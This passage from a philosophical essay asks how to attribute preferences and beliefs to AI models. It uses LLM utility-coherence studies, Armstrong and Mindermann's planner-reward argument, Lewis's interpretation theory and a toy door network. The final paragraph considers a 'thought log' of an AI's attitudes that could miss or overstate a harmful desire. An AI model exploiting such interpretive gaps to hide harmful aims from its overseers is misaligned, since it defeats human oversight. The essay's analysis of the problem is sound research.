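Nearly every combination of model and task broke the rule by more than chance would explain, and significant violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

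Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture model, which treats each answer as coming from one of several rankings, each with its own probability of use. This often predicted held-out answers better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of 4.9 rankings and Gemma 4 31B needed one, although Gemma 4 needed 3.1 for jokes. The high figures are less certain, because the method reliably recovered up to four rankings from artificial data but did worse with five. A model can also need several rankings without having several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B needed 4.9 for the sizes of cities, which are a matter of fact.

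These findings are compatible with the 94.4% accuracy of a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues used different models and questions, and they tested whether one ranking fails more than chance would explain. A ranking can fail that test and still predict most choices correctly. If an approximate fit is enough, many models probably have something like a utility function for simple questions about outcomes. No experiment here comes close to testing one U against all of a model's behavior.

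A related study concerns beliefs instead. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should match the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items, but no single utility function reproduced the answers accurately. Since the preferences were someone else's, this is evidence that a model's opinions about a person are inconsistent, but the model's own desires could still be coherent.

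### Planners and rewards

Allowing for mistakes makes it easier to fit an interpretation to a subject, but the interpreter must then work out how the subject gets from wants to acts, as well as what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent the wants as a reward function R and the process as a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the interpreter already knows the whole policy.

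"Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. Behavior alone therefore can't rule out any hypothesis about what a subject wants. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids this result by assuming a rational or nearly rational planner.

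It is natural to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length and argue that this doesn't help:

1. A very short program can compute the policy from any compatible pair, by applying p to R. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Short programs can also build certain degenerate pairs from the policy. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
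3. A pair that we would find reasonable has to describe the subject's actual biases and aims, which they argue takes a longer program.
4. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The pair (−p, −R) fits exactly as well as (p, R), is about as simple, and has the opposite reward.

The result is informal, because description length depends on the choice of language.

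For the door network, these pairs include the following.

| What the network wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It performs its four acts whatever the reward |
| To do exactly what it does | It takes the act with the highest reward |
| Not to do what it does | It takes the act with the lowest reward |
| The empty door | It trusts the lamps and takes the act with the lowest expected utility |

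In the last row, the network has a credence of 8/9 that the coin is on the right when both lamps point right, dislikes the coin, and goes there anyway. On the reversed reading, by contrast, it distrusts the lamps and chooses well. The beliefs in the last row are exactly what the network's training examples support, so charity toward its beliefs can't exclude this pair.

### Whether anything inside the network decides

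Armstrong and Mindermann's interpreter sees only the policy, but an engineer can look inside the network. Suppose a larger network receives its goal as a separate input, such as the color of the door to find. The engineer can change the goal and watch the acts change, which rules out a planner that ignores the reward. But changing the goal can't rule out the negative pair, because −p(−R) equals p(R) for every R. The sign also has little physical meaning, since an engineer could rewire the door network to store the negative of each score and take the lowest, and the same lamps would still lead to the same acts.

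Lewis's standard of rationality excludes the negative pairs. Part of a desire's common-sense role is that it tends to make people do what they expect will satisfy it, so a state that always makes a subject do the opposite isn't that desire. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an interpreter needs "normative assumptions" that can't be learned from observation. They add that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational. Lewis's common-sense theory of persons is a proposal about what those shared assumptions are.

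Rationality alone doesn't exclude the other two rows of the table. If the network wants nothing, every act ties for best, and if it wants only to do what it does, it always succeeds. The principles of humanity have to exclude these interpretations, but they provide little guidance for a device with two inputs.

A modest standard also allows disputes about degree, as attempts to measure models' preferences show. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses fifteen choice tasks to jointly estimate what models prefer and how imperfectly they choose. It assumes that models are exponentially more likely to choose better options, except during occasional *lapses*, when they choose at random.

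Suppose a model picks x over y 70% of the time. Under a logistic choice rule without lapses, x is better than y by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the model instead lapses and chooses at random 30% of the time, it must choose x in about 79% of the remaining cases, and the difference is about 1.30. Data from many tasks can distinguish these two explanations, since lapses also cause errors on easy choices. But the result still depends partly on the assumed form of error, which the model's answers don't determine.

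### Weighing the constraints

When no interpretation satisfies every principle, the interpreter has to compromise. Hattiangadi offers one model of this, in which the principles vote on interpretations. Suppose Ms Charity ranks interpretation X above Y and Y above Z, Ms Rationalization ranks them Y, Z, X, and Ms Naturalness ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so whichever interpretation is chosen, a majority prefers another.

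Chawla and colleagues use the same paradox to explain cycles in a model's answers. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions. If we scored the interpretations on each criterion instead of only ranking them, the theorem would not apply, but we would need a common scale for comparing a strange belief with an irrational act.

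Elliott would replace Hattiangadi's three criteria with two, fit and humanity. Fit comes first, so humanity serves "primarily" to choose among schemes that fit equally well. A strict order of priority can't produce a cycle in the ranking of schemes.

But a strict order would be too strict. Imagine a lopsided door network, which goes right whenever the lamps agree and stays when they disagree. Three interpretations are worth comparing:

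- It wants the coin and trusts the lamps, but makes a mistake when both point left. Going right then has an expected utility of 0.11, against 0.89 for going left.
- It wants the coin and believes that agreeing lamps, whichever way they point, mean the coin is probably on the right.
- It wants only to go right when the lamps agree.

Only the interpretation with the mistake fails to fit. If fit always came first, we would have to reject it in favor of the interpretations with the strange belief or the strange desire. Any behavior perfectly fits some utility function, so no subject would ever count as making a mistake. Elliott insists that common sense allows for mistakes, so he can't mean that fit always comes first, and the word "primarily" allows for exceptions.

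One repair is to treat interpretations as fitting equally well when they differ by only a few errors, and then use the principle of humanity to choose between them. For the lopsided network, this favors the mistaken coin-seeker if one error in four is tolerable, but common sense doesn't settle how many errors to tolerate. Comparing the network with others of its kind can help, since the error is more plausible if most of them go left when both lamps point left. If the network has no obvious kind, the interpreter must again weigh one mistake against one odd belief.

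### Fragments

Lewis also handled inconsistency by dividing the subject's beliefs into fragments. In a 1982 paper, he recalled having thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He attributed this to his beliefs being in overlapping fragments, each consistent, with different fragments guiding him in different situations. Describing such a person takes a set of credence functions rather than a single one.

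The same treatment suits some language models. The model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome didn't name the tower when asked what Rome had. It could have one fragment that governs its answers to questions about the tower and another for questions about the city.

Allowing fragments makes many more interpretations fit, so it is harder to single one out. The lopsided network now has a perfect interpretation on which it always wants the coin. In one fragment, which is active unless both lamps point left, the network trusts the lamps. In the other, it takes two left-pointing lamps as a sign that the coin is on the right. With a separate fragment for each lamp setting, an interpreter can fit all 81 functions without changing the desire for the coin. The interpreter therefore needs a presumption against unnecessary fragments, and has to weigh one more fragment against one more mistake.

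Chawla and colleagues' rankings look like Lewis's fragments, but fragments operate in different situations, whereas the mixture picks a ranking at random for each answer. If a model answers exactly the same prompt immediately, its activations before the answer are the same each time, so it isn't switching between inner states. The randomness enters when a program draws a word from the model's probabilities. (A model that reasons in writing first can reach different states, because its own text varies.) Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings. To turn this into an interpretation in Lewis's sense, someone would have to find the inner states that correspond to those rankings.

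### What to say when schemes tie

If several conflicting schemes of interpretation remain tied for best, Lewis says that Karl's attitudes are indeterminate where the schemes disagree. He thinks we can still naturally attribute to Karl either only what all the tied schemes agree on or, "more daringly", everything that any of them assigns.

He compares this to the problem of truth in inconsistent fiction. Dr. Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in another. A cautious reader says only that Watson was wounded. A more daring one says that he was wounded in the shoulder and that he was wounded in the leg, but not that he had two wounds.

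The cautious way preserves more when the tied readings are closer together. If the only tied readings of the door network are versions of the coin-seeking one, which assign staying a value anywhere from 2/3 to 8/9, they all imply that the network likes the coin best and the empty door least. If the reversed and lamp-following readings are also tied, the three have almost nothing in common except that the network's act is at least as good as the alternatives.

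On the daring way, the same network wants the coin, wants the empty door, and wants only to go where both lamps point. When both lamps point right, it is fairly sure that the coin is on the right and also fairly sure that it is on the left. We can't combine these attitudes into a single plan or expected-utility calculation, because each belief belongs with the desire from its own scheme. Tied schemes are rival descriptions of the same whole subject, so the attitudes don't describe an inner conflict between fragments, which are different parts of a subject's beliefs, each with its own effects.

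The choice would affect a thought log, Chalmers's proposed running list of an AI system's attitudes. Suppose two schemes tie, and one gives a network a harmful desire while the other gives it a harmless one. A cautious log would omit both desires, so its reader would not learn of the harmful one. A daring log would list both, but it would also list a harmful desire for any network whose behavior happened to fit one, including many that engineers had no other reason to fear.
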